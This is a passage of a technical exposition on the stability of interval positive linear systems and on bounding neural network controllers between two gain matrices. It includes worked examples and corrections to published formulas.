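$$x^\top M x \;\le\; -x^\top P x + \Big(\sum_i |x_i|\Big)^2 = x^\top(-P + zz^\top)x,$$

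if $z$ has the signs of $x$. The whole interval is therefore Hurwitz exactly when $-P + zz^\top$ is negative definite for every sign vector $z$, which is equivalent to $z^\top P^{-1} z < 1$.

Each sign vector $z$ splits the $n$ nodes of a network into two groups. Suppose the network has $m$ links, $c$ of which run between the groups, and let $Q$ have $n$ on the diagonal, $-1$ for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. Then $z^\top Q z = n^2 - 2m + 4c$. If $P^{-1} = Q/\mu$ for a positive number $\mu$, the interval is stable exactly when $n^2 - 2m + 4c < \mu$ for every split. A fast stability test would therefore give a fast way to find the largest $c$, which is the NP-hard maximum-cut problem.

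Some special cases are easier. *Stability Testing of Matrix Polytopes* gives a polynomial-time algorithm when the number of uncertain entries is fixed in advance. For symmetric intervals, Rohn's $2^{n-1}$ test matrices suffice. If an engineer instead wants one quadratic Lyapunov function for the whole interval, *A new vertex result* (2007) reduces the check from $2^{n^2}$ vertices to $2^{2n}$ specially constructed systems, which is still about a million systems for ten states.

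The hard part of Rohn's construction is finding the worst sign vector. If a symmetric matrix $M$ is Metzler, replacing every $x_i$ by $|x_i|$ never lowers $x^\top M x$, so the worst sign vector is always the vector of ones and no search is needed. A similar simplification holds for nonsymmetric Metzler matrices.

### The one-endpoint theorem

Suppose $A_{\text{low}}$ is Metzler. Then every matrix in the interval is Metzler, and all of them are Hurwitz exactly when $A_{\text{high}}$ is.

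For the first part, each off-diagonal entry of a member $A$ is at least the corresponding entry of $A_{\text{low}}$, which is nonnegative. For the second, suppose $A_{\text{high}}$ is Hurwitz. By the column test there is a vector $v > 0$ with $v^\top A_{\text{high}} < 0$. Since $A \le A_{\text{high}}$ and $v$ is positive,

$$v^\top A \;\le\; v^\top A_{\text{high}} \;<\; 0.$$

So $A$ passes the column test with the same $v$ and is therefore Hurwitz. Conversely, if all members of the interval are Hurwitz, then so is $A_{\text{high}}$, because it is one of them.

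In this proof, the lower endpoint guarantees that states stay nonnegative, and the upper endpoint guarantees that they decay. The proof does not use the diagonal of $A_{\text{low}}$, so an engineer needs no lower bound on the diagonal entries. In the counterexample above, the entry $-2$ in the corner of $A_{\text{low}}$ violates the Metzler condition, so the theorem does not apply.

In the running example with $u = -3y$, the theorem extends the earlier bound $y' \le -y$ from the upper endpoint to every plant in the interval. A better choice of weights gives a faster guaranteed rate. For $v = (26, 21, 23)$,

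$$v^\top \begin{bmatrix} -7 & 3 & 2 \\ 4 & -9 & 3 \\ 2 & 3 & -7 \end{bmatrix} = -2v^\top,$$

so $V = 26x_1 + 21x_2 + 23x_3$ satisfies $V' \le -2V$ for every plant. No certificate for the whole interval can guarantee more, because the dominant eigenvalue of the upper endpoint is $-2$.

*NP-hardness of some linear control design problems* proves that deciding whether an interval contains any stable matrix is NP-hard in general. For a Metzler interval, the same comparison shows that testing the lower endpoint is enough. If some member $A$ is stable, then $v^\top A < 0$ for some $v > 0$, so $v^\top A_{\text{low}} \le v^\top A < 0$ and $A_{\text{low}}$ is stable too.

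### Other functions that work for the whole interval

A Hurwitz upper endpoint guarantees many common Lyapunov functions besides the linear one. *Positive Interval System Dynamics Explored via Vertex Representatives vs. Vertex Majorizations* (Pastravanu, Matcovschi and Pauca, 2018) proves that, for every $p$ from 1 to infinity, $A_{\text{high}}$ is Hurwitz exactly when the interval has a common Lyapunov function built from a weighted $p$-norm. The column, diagonal and row tests give the functions for $p = 1$, $2$ and $\infty$.

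They also give explicit weights. Let $r$ and $\ell$ be right and left eigenvectors of $A_{\text{high}}$ for its dominant eigenvalue, and suppose both are positive, which is guaranteed when every state influences every other, directly or through other states. Then

$$\sum_i \ell_i|x_i|, \qquad \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\ell_i}{r_i}x_i^2}, \qquad \max_i \frac{|x_i|}{r_i}$$

all decay at least as fast as the slowest mode of $A_{\text{high}}$. In the running example with $u = -3y$, $r = (1,1,1)$ and $\ell = (26,21,23)$. The third function shows that if all states start between $-1$ and $1$, they lie between $-e^{-2t}$ and $e^{-2t}$ at time $t$, whichever plant in the interval is the true one. Absolute values make these functions valid for negative states too, as long as the controller is linear.

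The theorem relies on the set having a largest member. Take two Metzler matrices that are not ordered:

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 3 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of each matrix are $-1$, but the average of the two matrices has an eigenvalue of $0.5$. For such sets, Pastravanu and colleagues use "representatives", which are matrices built by taking each row, or each column, from any matrix in the set. Here, taking each column from the matrix where it is larger gives off-diagonal entries of 3 and an eigenvalue of 2, so no weighted sum works for both matrices.

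### Plants that change over time

So far the plant has been fixed but unknown. Entries can also drift or jump during operation, as when a tire heats up or a valve sticks. In general, stability of every fixed matrix in a set says little about a system that moves between them. For example, let

$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ -100 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 100 \\ -10 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

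Every matrix in the interval spanned by these entries has trace $-2$ and a determinant above 100, so all are Hurwitz. Under $A_1$ alone, the state spirals into zero along a tall ellipse, and under $A_2$ alone, along a wide one. A quarter turn under $A_1$, which takes about 0.05 time units, carries the state from $(1,0)$ to roughly $(0, -3.0)$. A quarter turn under $A_2$ then carries it to about $(-9.1, 0)$. Each repetition of this pair of turns multiplies the state's magnitude by about nine, so the state diverges.

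This cannot happen in a Metzler interval whose upper endpoint is Hurwitz. Let $A(t)$ vary in any way within the interval. The states stay nonnegative because the argument for that uses only the signs of the entries at the moment a state reaches zero. And since the same $v$ works for every member,

$$V' = v^\top A(t)x \;\le\; v^\top A_{\text{high}}x \;\le\; -\varepsilon V$$

at every instant. The guaranteed rate $\varepsilon$ is the same as for a fixed plant, and there is no limit on how fast the entries may change.

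### Uncertain actuators and sensors

The stability theorem of Montazeri and Siami treats $B$ and $C$ as known exactly. In practice, a pump may deliver 10% less than its rated flow, and a sensor may read 10% high. Let $B$ and $C$ be nonnegative interval matrices, and let the controller be $u = Ky$ with a known gain matrix $K$. The closed-loop matrix is $A + BKC$, and we need to find the largest and smallest possible values of each entry.

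If all entries of $K$ are negative, larger entries in $B$ and $C$ make the closed-loop matrix smaller. The upper endpoint therefore uses $A_{\text{high}}$ with the lowest $B$ and $C$, so stability is most at risk when the actuators and sensors are weakest. The lower endpoint uses the highest $B$ and $C$, so positivity is most at risk when they are strongest. If the gains are positive, the upper endpoint uses the highest $B$ and $C$, and the lower endpoint uses the lowest.

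In the running example with $u = -3y$, suppose every entry of $B$ and $C$ can be off by up to 10%. At the upper endpoint, the feedback subtracts $3 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 2.43$ from each entry, so the row sums are $7 - 7.29 = -0.29$ and the loop is still stable. At the lower endpoint, it subtracts 3.63, which leaves 0.37 as the smallest off-diagonal entry, so the matrix is still Metzler. Stability is lost when the errors in both $B$ and $C$ reach about 11.8%, while positivity would hold up to about 15.5%.

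When $K$ has entries of both signs, one can split it as $K = K^+ - K^-$, with both parts nonnegative, and bound the closed loop from above by

$$A_{\text{high}} + B_{\text{high}}K^+C_{\text{high}} - B_{\text{low}}K^-C_{\text{low}}.$$

The lower bound is $A_{\text{low}} + B_{\text{low}}K^+C_{\text{low}} - B_{\text{high}}K^-C_{\text{high}}$. If this bound is Metzler and the upper bound is Hurwitz, every loop is stable. But the upper bound may not correspond to any actual plant, because it can use an actuator's highest strength in one term and its lowest in another.

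*Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity* (Horáček, Hladík and Černý, 2016) gives an example of interval arithmetic overestimating a range. If $x$ lies between $-2$ and $1$, then $x^2$ lies between $0$ and $4$, but multiplying the interval by itself gives a range from $-2$ to $4$, because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated. If every variable occurs only once in an expression, the computed range is exact.

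For a control example, let the controller measure both states and let

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1.5 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} b \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad K = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad A + BK = \begin{bmatrix} -b & b \\ 1 & -1.5 \end{bmatrix},$$

with $b$ between 1 and 2. The determinant is $0.5b$, so every loop is stable. The upper bound has first row $(-1, 2)$ and determinant $-0.5$, so it is unstable.

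The row test avoids this false alarm. With $w = (5,4)$, the first entry of $(A+BK)w$ is $-5b + 4b = -b$ and the second is $5 - 6 = -1$. Both are negative for every $b$ in the interval, so this one $w$ certifies that all the loops are stable.

This always works when the controller measures every state and all the loops are Metzler. Row $i$ of $A + BK$ depends only on row $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$, so any mixture of rows from different loops is itself a possible loop. It then follows from the result of Pastravanu and colleagues on row representatives that a common $w$ exists whenever every loop is Hurwitz. Finding it is still a linear program. Write $Kw = p - q$ with $p, q \ge 0$, and require

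$$A_{\text{high}}w + B_{\text{high}}p - B_{\text{low}}q < 0.$$

Repeated variables can also cause false alarms in $A$ alone. Suppose two tanks exchange liquid, at rate $a$ from the first to the second and at rate $b$ back, and each drains at rate 1. The matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1-a & b \\ a & -1-b \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both column sums are $-1$, so the tanks empty for any nonnegative $a$ and $b$. But if $a$ and $b$ each lie between 1 and 2 and an engineer records only the interval of each entry, the upper endpoint has $-2$ on the diagonal and 2 off it. Its dominant eigenvalue is 0, so it fails the test. This endpoint describes tanks in which more liquid arrives in each tank than was transferred from the other. The engineer can instead keep $a$ and $b$ as the unknowns and look for one $v$ that passes the column test at all four combinations of their extreme values. Because the matrix is linear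 in $a$ and $b$, such a $v$ also works for every value in between.

### Earlier results on interval positive systems

The theorem has a discrete-time version. If every entry of $F_{\text{low}}$ is nonnegative, every matrix in the interval has spectral radius below 1 exactly when $F_{\text{high}}$ does. The proof is the same, with $v^\top F \le v^\top F_{\text{high}} < v^\top$. *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lur'e System with Neural Network Feedback* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and colleagues, 2025) traces the one-endpoint result to work by Shafai and co-authors on such systems, and uses it to study how large a perturbation a stable loop can tolerate.

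In *A necessary and sufficient condition for the stability of nonnegative interval discrete systems*, Shafai, Perev and colleagues (1991) established such a condition for the case where every entry has an interval. In a published comment, Mori and Kokame (1992) derived the condition from their own 1987 work and showed that it guarantees stability for a wider class of systems. In a second comment, Chen (1993) argued that the condition follows easily from well-known facts about nonnegative matrices and is more convenient to state in terms of M-matrices.

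Rohn's report proves the M-matrix version, which says that all members of an interval are nonsingular M-matrices exactly when both endpoints are. This can be checked in polynomial time. Applied to $-A$, it gives the one-endpoint theorem with a redundant step, because if $-A_{\text{high}}$ is a nonsingular M-matrix, then $-A_{\text{low}}$ is one too as long as its off-diagonal entries are nonpositive.

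Kaczorek and Ruszewski (2022), in *Global Stability of Discrete-Time Feedback Nonlinear Systems with Descriptor Positive Linear Parts*, extend the setting to nonlinear feedback and to discrete-time models in which some equations are algebraic constraints. The feedback passes through a nonlinear element whose output stays between zero and a fixed multiple of its input. They test both endpoints and keep the stricter limit on the feedback gain. In their worked example, the lower endpoint allows gains up to 2.857 and the upper one up to 1.866, so the upper endpoint sets the limit, as the theorem predicts.

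*On the Global Stability of Fractional Feedback Nonlinear Systems with Interval Matrices* (Kaczorek, 2026) adds intervals for $B$ and $C$ and allows fractional derivatives, which depend on the whole past of the state and can model large modern capacitors. The gains in this paper are positive, so the upper endpoint should be paired with the highest $B$ and $C$. A negative stabilizing gain would require pairing it with the lowest $B$ and $C$.

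One of Kaczorek's examples is a circuit with two resistances, one between 3 and 3.2 and the other between 2 and 2.1. The gain can be as high as 2.4 with the lowest resistances and about 2.54 with the highest. Resistances enter the matrix with a minus sign, so the lowest ones give the upper endpoint, and 2.4 is the correct limit.

Testing both endpoints is safe there because one matrix is larger in every entry. Both papers also use pairs in which some entries rise while others fall, and their proofs consider only weighted averages of the two matrices. That leaves out most of the interval. In another example, Kaczorek gives the bounds

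$$\begin{bmatrix} -3 & 1 \\ 2 & -4 \end{bmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} -4 & 2 \\ 3 & -5 \end{bmatrix}$$

and computes a gain matrix for which both closed loops are stable. If each entry can vary independently between its two values, the largest member has diagonal entries $-3$ and $-4$ and off-diagonal entries 2 and 3. With Kaczorek's gain matrix and the highest $B$ and $C$, its closed loop has an eigenvalue of about $+1$, so the gain does not stabilize the whole interval. To apply the theorem correctly to such bounds, one must first build the upper endpoint by taking the larger value of each entry.

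## Bounding a neural network between two gain matrices

The one-endpoint theorem requires a lowest and a highest closed-loop matrix. With a linear controller, both come from the plant's intervals. A neural network has no gain matrix, so we must first bound it between two gain matrices.

### The form the bound must have

Suppose the plant has $p$ measured outputs and $m$ inputs. A sector bound for a controller $\Phi$ is a pair of $m \times p$ matrices $\Sigma_1 \le \Sigma_2$ such that

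$$\Sigma_1 y \;\le\; \Phi(y) \;\le\; \Sigma_2 y \qquad \text{for every } y \ge 0.$$

A local sector bound requires this only for $y$ in a stated range. If $B$, $C$ and the state $x$ are nonnegative, then

$$(A + B\Sigma_1 C)x \;\le\; Ax + B\Phi(Cx) \;\le\; (A + B\Sigma_2 C)x,$$

so the nonlinear loop runs between two linear ones, which is what the stability theorem for the whole loop relies on.

A small network serves as the example from here on:

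$$\Phi(y) = -2\tanh(y) - \tanh(0.5y).$$

The network $\Phi$ has two hidden neurons with input weights 1 and 0.5, output weights $-2$ and $-1$, and no biases. The ratio $\Phi(y)/y$ is close to $-2.5$ near zero and rises to $-1.985$ at $y = 1$. The tightest sector bound for $0 \le y \le 1$ is therefore $[-2.5, -1.985]$.

Most tools for bounding neural networks don't return a pair of gain matrices, so Montazeri Hedesh and Siami (2024) built their own bound in *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity*. Interval bound propagation, for example, returns a box of possible outputs. For the small network and $0 \le y \le 1$, the box is $-1.985 \le u \le 0$. At $y = 0.01$ the network's output is about $-0.025$, but the box still allows any value from $-1.985$ to $0$. Because the box allows $u = 0$ for every $y$ in this range, we cannot use it to prove that the controller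 stabilizes an unstable plant.

The method CROWN returns straight lines instead of constants, but the lines have offsets, as *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) describes. If we bound each $\tanh$ from above by its tangent at the middle of its range, the small network satisfies

$$-0.148 - 2.043y \;\le\; \Phi(y) \;\le\; -1.985y.$$

The upper line happens to pass through zero and is a valid sector bound. The lower line is not a valid sector bound because it allows an input of $-0.148$ at $y = 0$.

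A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change with the input. The small network has a Lipschitz constant of 2.5, so $|\Phi(y)| \le 2.5|y|$. This bound vanishes at zero, but it does not distinguish a controller that pushes the state down from one that pushes it up. It is also a single number, whereas a sector bound has a separate entry for each output-input pair.

### A global bound from absolute weights

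Montazeri Hedesh and Siami consider networks without biases. Let $c$ be a number with $|\varphi(v)| \le c|v|$ for every $v$; $c = 1$ works for ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent. Let $|W|$ be the matrix of absolute values of the entries of $W$.

Since $y \ge 0$, the first hidden layer satisfies $|h_1| \le c|W_1|y$. Each further layer multiplies by its weights and applies $\varphi$ again, so

$$|h_{k+1}| \;\le\; c\,|W_{k+1}h_k| \;\le\; c\,|W_{k+1}|\,|h_k|.$$

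By induction over the $q$ hidden layers and a last multiplication by the output weights,

$$-\Gamma y \;\le\; \Phi(y) \;\le\; \Gamma y, \qquad \Gamma = c^q\,|W_{q+1}|\,|W_q| \cdots |W_1|.$$

For the small network, $\Gamma = 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0.5 = 2.5$. The lower bound of $-2.5$ is exact, because the network has that slope at zero. The upper bound of $+2.5$ is very loose, because the network's output is never positive when $y \ge 0$.

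That loss of sign has a serious consequence. Because $\Gamma$, $B$ and $C$ are nonnegative, $A$ itself lies between $A - B\Gamma C$ and $A + B\Gamma C$. If the lower matrix is Metzler and the upper one is Hurwitz, then by the one-endpoint theorem $A$ is both. The global bound can therefore certify a loop only if the plant is already positive and stable without control. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami remark that the stability theorem does not require a Metzler $A$. This is true of the theorem, but with their symmetric bound the requirement comes back. Their test plant,

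$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -5 & 1 \\ 3 & -5 \end{bmatrix},$$

does meet it. The plant in the running example is unstable, so no network could pass there with this bound.

### A local bound, layer by layer

One can recover the sign by limiting the range of $y$ and examining how each neuron behaves within it. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) does this for networks without biases. Montazeri and Siami use nearly the same procedure for the network in the running example.

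The procedure starts with interval arithmetic. Let $v_k = W_k h_{k-1}$ be the vector of inputs to the neurons in layer $k$, and split the weights by sign into $W_k = W_k^+ + W_k^-$, where $W_k^+$ keeps the positive entries and $W_k^-$ the negative ones. If $h_{k-1}$ lies between $h_{\text{low}}$ and $h_{\text{high}}$, then

$$W_k^+ h_{\text{low}} + W_k^- h_{\text{high}} \;\le\; v_k \;\le\; W_k^+ h_{\text{high}} + W_k^- h_{\text{low}}.$$

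An increasing activation function maps the endpoints of its input interval to the endpoints of its output interval, so one pass through the network gives a range $[v_{\text{low}}, v_{\text{high}}]$ for each neuron's input.

These ranges are constants, so they do not yet form a sector bound, but we use them to limit the slope $\varphi(v)/v$ of each neuron. For the hyperbolic tangent, this slope is 1 at $v = 0$ and falls as $|v|$ grows. Suppose we already know that $Ly \le v \le Uy$ for a neuron, where $L$ and $U$ are row vectors. There are three cases.

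- If $v$ is never negative, its slope is smallest at $v_{\text{high}}$ and largest at $v_{\text{low}}$. Hence $\varphi(v)$ lies between $\frac{\varphi(v_{\text{high}})}{v_{\text{high}}}Ly$ and $\frac{\varphi(v_{\text{low}})}{v_{\text{low}}}Uy$.
- If $v$ is never positive, the largest slope occurs at $v_{\text{high}}$, the end nearer zero. But multiplying a negative $v$ by a larger slope gives a lower value, so the same two formulas hold.
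- If $v$ can have either sign, let $s$ be the largest slope. Then $\varphi(v)$ lies between $-s|L|y$ and $s|U|y$.

Where an endpoint is zero, the slope there means the derivative $\varphi'(0)$.

The bounds in the last case can be tightened with no drawback. A positive $\varphi(v)$ requires a positive $v$, so only the positive entries of $U$ matter for the upper bound and only the negative entries of $L$ for the lower. For a neuron that computes $\tanh(y_1 - y_2)$, the published rule gives the bounds $\pm(y_1 + y_2)$, while the tighter rule gives $-y_2 \le \tanh(y_1 - y_2) \le y_1$. With ReLU, the lower bound can be zero.

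These rules give matrices $P_k$ and $Q_k$ with $P_k y \le h_k \le Q_k y$ for the whole layer. To pass on to the next layer, we split its weights by sign again:

$$L_{k+1} = W_{k+1}^+ P_k + W_{k+1}^- Q_k, \qquad U_{k+1} = W_{k+1}^+ Q_k + W_{k+1}^- P_k.$$

A negative weight turns an upper bound into a lower one, so $P_k$ and $Q_k$ change places. The recursion starts with $L_1 = U_1 = W_1$. Since the output layer has no activation, $L_{q+1}$ and $U_{q+1}$ form the sector bound.

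For the small network on $0 \le y \le 1$, the neurons' inputs range over $[0, 1]$ and $[0, 0.5]$. Their slopes lie between $\tanh(1) = 0.762$ and 1, and between $\tanh(0.5)/0.5 = 0.924$ and 1. Multiplying by the input weights gives

$$P_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.762 \\ 0.462 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both output weights are negative, so the lower bound uses $Q_1$ and the upper one uses $P_1$:

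$$-2(1) - 0.5 = -2.5, \qquad -2(0.762) - 0.462 = -1.985.$$

This is the tightest possible bound, and it keeps the controller's sign.

The bound depends on the range of $y$. On $0 \le y \le 4.5$, the neurons saturate and the bound widens to $[-2.5, -0.66]$. The network of Montazeri and Siami keeps the bound $[-3, -2.44]$ out to 4.5, so it must stay close to linear there. For another trained network, Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami extended the range to $y = 12.2$, where the upper bound reached $-1.276$, the highest gain at which their two-state plant is stable.

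The recursion is not always exact. For example, when $\Phi(y) = -2\tanh(y) + \tanh(2y)$ on $0 \le y \le 1$, the ratio of $\Phi(y)$ to $y$ lies between $-0.559$ and 0, but the recursion returns $[-1.036, 0.477]$. The output weights have opposite signs, so the upper bound combines the first neuron's ratio at $y = 1$ with the second's limiting ratio at $y = 0$. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) calls this loss the dependency problem. The same effect made interval arithmetic overestimate the range of $x^2$.

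### Errors in the published formulas

Both 2025 papers also state the result as a closed product over all layers, but this product is wrong. In Montazeri and Siami's version, the lower bound is $L_{q+1}$ multiplied by $P_q, \dots, P_1$. $L_{q+1}$ already contains the slopes of all earlier layers, so the product includes them twice.

The mistake is visible in the matrix sizes. For the small network, $L_2$ is $1 \times 1$ and $P_1$ is $2 \times 1$, so their product cannot be a single gain. When every layer has one neuron, the sizes match but the formula gives a wrong answer. For $\Phi(y) = -\tanh(2y)$ on $0 \le y \le 1$, the recursion gives the correct bound $[-2, -0.964]$, whereas the product gives $-1.928$ for both ends, as if the network were linear. At $y = 1$ the network's output is only $-0.964$, so the formula overstates the corrective feedback there by a factor of two, which could lead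 an engineer to certify an unstable loop.

The version in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis* stops the product one layer earlier and multiplies by $W_1$. For the same network it gives $[-4, -1.928]$, with the same false upper bound. Both papers derive their formula from a sound recursion. Their published bounds probably come from that recursion, since the product has the wrong dimensions when hidden layers have several neurons.

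The conditions on the activation also need correcting. Montazeri and Siami ask only that it be monotone, but the slope formulas also require that the slope $\varphi(v)/v$ never increase as $v$ moves away from zero. The shifted softplus function $\ln(1 + e^v) - \ln 2$ is increasing and zero at zero, but its slope grows from 0.620 at $v = 1$ to 0.717 at $v = 2$, so on that interval the formulas would put the lower bound above the upper one. Using the smallest and largest slopes over the whole interval, instead of the slopes at its ends, fixes this.

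### Networks with biases

Setting $y = 0$ in the definition forces $\Phi(0) = 0$, so a network whose output at zero is not zero has no sector bound at all. Biases are still possible if their effects cancel at $y = 0$. An example is

$$\Phi(y) = -2\tanh(y + 0.5) + 2\tanh(0.5).$$

On $0 \le y \le 1$, the ratio $\Phi(y)/y$ lies between $-1.573$ and $-0.886$, so a good sector bound exists.

Montazeri and Siami extend the recursion to biases by turning each constant into a multiple of $y$. If a single output $y$ lies between $a_1$ and $a_2$, with $a_1 > 0$, then a positive bias $b$ satisfies

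$$\frac{b}{a_2}\,y \;\le\; b \;\le\; \frac{b}{a_1}\,y.$$

For a negative bias the two sides change places. The method adds these slopes to $L_k$ and $U_k$ at every layer.

As $a_1$ approaches zero, $b/a_1$ grows without limit. In the example above, the method gives about $[-9.8, 7.4]$ on $0.1 \le y \le 1$ and $[-93, 91]$ on $0.01 \le y \le 1$. The two biases cancel at zero, but the method bounds each separately, so it cannot use the cancellation.

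Montazeri and Siami exclude $y = 0$ from the range when biases are present. A trajectory that converges to zero eventually leaves any range that excludes a neighborhood of zero, so a bound that holds only on such a range cannot prove convergence. Their example avoids this problem because its network has no biases.

The method makes a further error when the plant has several outputs, because it fills the whole row with the same slope. The lower bound for a positive bias then becomes $(b/a_2)(y_1 + \dots + y_p)$. With two outputs, both equal to $a_2$, this bound is $2b$, which exceeds $b$. The upper bound for a negative bias fails in the same way. Dividing by the sum of the outputs' upper limits instead of by $a_2$ corrects both bounds.

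Other verification methods also have difficulty near the equilibrium. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) explains that both sides of a Lyapunov inequality vanish there, so a verifier can report points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium as potential counterexamples. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) excludes a small neighborhood of the equilibrium from the check, so the check does not establish asymptotic stability. Slope bounds avoid this difficulty because a bound of the form $\Sigma y$ shrinks in proportion to $y$.

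A better treatment of biases measures every signal from its value at the equilibrium. Write $h^*$ and $v^*$ for the equilibrium values in the hidden layers. Then

$$v_k - v_k^* = W_k(h_{k-1} - h_{k-1}^*),$$

and the bias has dropped out. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) uses this step to extend its certificates to networks with biases. In the recursion, the slope of a neuron becomes

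$$\frac{\varphi(v) - \varphi(v^*)}{v - v^*}.$$

For the example, $v^* = 0.5$ and this slope lies between 0.443 and 0.786. Multiplying by $-2$ gives the exact bounds $[-1.573, -0.886]$. The extreme slopes may now occur inside the interval instead of at its ends, because the hyperbolic tangent is convex below zero and concave above it.

Another way to remove the biases is to bound the derivatives. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories*, start from a consequence of the mean value theorem. If the Jacobian of $\Phi$ stays within an interval matrix $[M]$, then $\Phi(y) - \Phi(0)$ equals some member of $[M]$ times $y$. For $y \ge 0$, the endpoints of $[M]$ therefore give a sector bound on $\Phi(y) - \Phi(0)$.

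Moving from 0 to $y$ one coordinate at a time gives tighter gain matrices, because column $j$ then depends only on derivatives at points where the later coordinates are zero. For $\Phi(y) = -\tanh(y_1 + y_2)$ with $y_1$ and $y_2$ between 0 and 1, the usual method gives $[-0.071, -0.071]$ as the upper gain matrix, and this method gives $[-0.420, -0.071]$.

Bounds from derivatives are valid but often looser than bounds from slopes measured from the equilibrium. In this case the recursion gives $[-0.482, -0.482]$. For the small network without biases, derivatives give $[-2.5, -1.233]$ on $0 \le y \le 1$, while the recursion gives $[-2.5, -1.985]$. The derivative bound is looser because the network flattens toward the far end of the range, and the slope from zero averages that flattening with the steeper part before it.

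### Comparison with a product of norms

The simplest Lipschitz bound is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami compared this product with their global bound on two networks, each with two inputs and one output. For the network with layers of 10, 10 and 1 neurons, their bound was $\pm[2.65, 1.61]$ and the product was 5.83. For the network with layers of 10, 15, 15 and 1 neurons, their bound was $\pm[2.75, 1.47]$ and the product was 6.45.

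To compare the row of two gains with the single number, we convert the row to a single gain on $\|y\|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $2.65y_1 + 1.61y_2$ is at most $3.10\|y\|$, so the global bound is 3.10, compared with 5.83. For the deeper network, it is 3.12, compared with 6.45. The global bound is about half as large in both cases, and the extra layer barely changed it.

Two small networks do not establish a general rule, and the order can reverse. Let

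$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product of norms is 2. The absolute weights give $\Gamma = [2, 2]$, whose norm is 2.83. Taking absolute values discards the cancellation between positive and negative weights, which has a larger effect in wide layers. For a $100 \times 100$ matrix of independent, normally distributed weights with mean zero, taking absolute values raises the norm about fourfold. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami acknowledge that their bound can be conservative and suggest local bounds as a remedy.

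### What newer bounding tools add

The recursion takes little compute, but it uses one fixed pair of slopes per neuron. Modern verifiers adjust their relaxations to the property they are checking. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues apply to control, won first place. α,β-CROWN combines splitting with gradient ascent, which improves the lines that bound each neuron.

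Splitting the range of $y$ also tightens the bounds from the sector recursion. For $-2\tanh(y) + \tanh(2y)$, the recursion gives $[-0.477, 0.152]$ on $0 \le y \le 0.5$ and $[-0.884, 0]$ on $0.5 \le y \le 1$. Together these give $[-0.884, 0.152]$ on $0 \le y \le 1$, compared with $[-1.036, 0.477]$ without the split. Smaller pieces bring the bounds closer to the true sector, $[-0.559, 0]$.

A verifier can also check a proposed sector bound directly, by proving that $\Phi(y) - \Sigma_2 y \le 0$ and $\Phi(y) - \Sigma_1 y \ge 0$ for every $y$ in a box. The competition's old specification format could not express linear inequalities like these, which relate outputs to inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format addressed such gaps in 2026.

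The neighborhood of zero needs separate treatment too. If a proposed gain is wrong by 0.5, the output error at $y = 10^{-4}$ is only $5 \times 10^{-5}$. An error this small would not refute another tool's proof in the 2026 competition, where a counterexample does not count if it meets the output constraints only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$. One can bound the slopes by the recursion on a small box around zero and use the verifier for the rest of the range.

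For networks with biases, tools that bound derivatives are more directly useful. *RecurJac* (2018) bounds each entry of the derivative matrix by sorting the products of weights by sign. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, uses interval bound propagation to find the range of each neuron's input, converts it into a range for the activation's derivative, and multiplies the resulting interval matrices layer by layer. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) replaces the constant bounds on the derivatives with linear ones. All three bound the derivative separately for each output-input pair, so their results convert into sector bounds.

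*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) also starts from slope limits on each neuron and proves that tighter limits never worsen its estimate. But it estimates a local Lipschitz constant, which bounds the size of the network's gain but not its sign, so it cannot show that a network stabilizes an unstable plant.

Davydov also describes a refinement that requires almost no extra computation. The loop depends on $\Phi$ only through $B\Phi(Cx)$, so one can multiply the output weights by $B$ before computing any bounds. Suppose two actuators act equally on the same state, and a hidden neuron drives them with weights $3$ and $-3$. The neuron's effects on that state cancel exactly in the merged weights, whereas bounding the two actuators separately would add their uncertainties.

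Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues instead start from the plant and refine the sector using the size of the perturbation that the loop can tolerate.

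## The stability certificate for the whole loop

An interval plant has a lower and an upper endpoint, and a sector-bounded network has a lower and an upper gain matrix. Together they give a lowest and a highest closed-loop matrix. For positive systems, tests on the linear systems with these two matrices can prove that the nonlinear loop is stable, although such tests are not enough in general.

### Aizerman's conjecture

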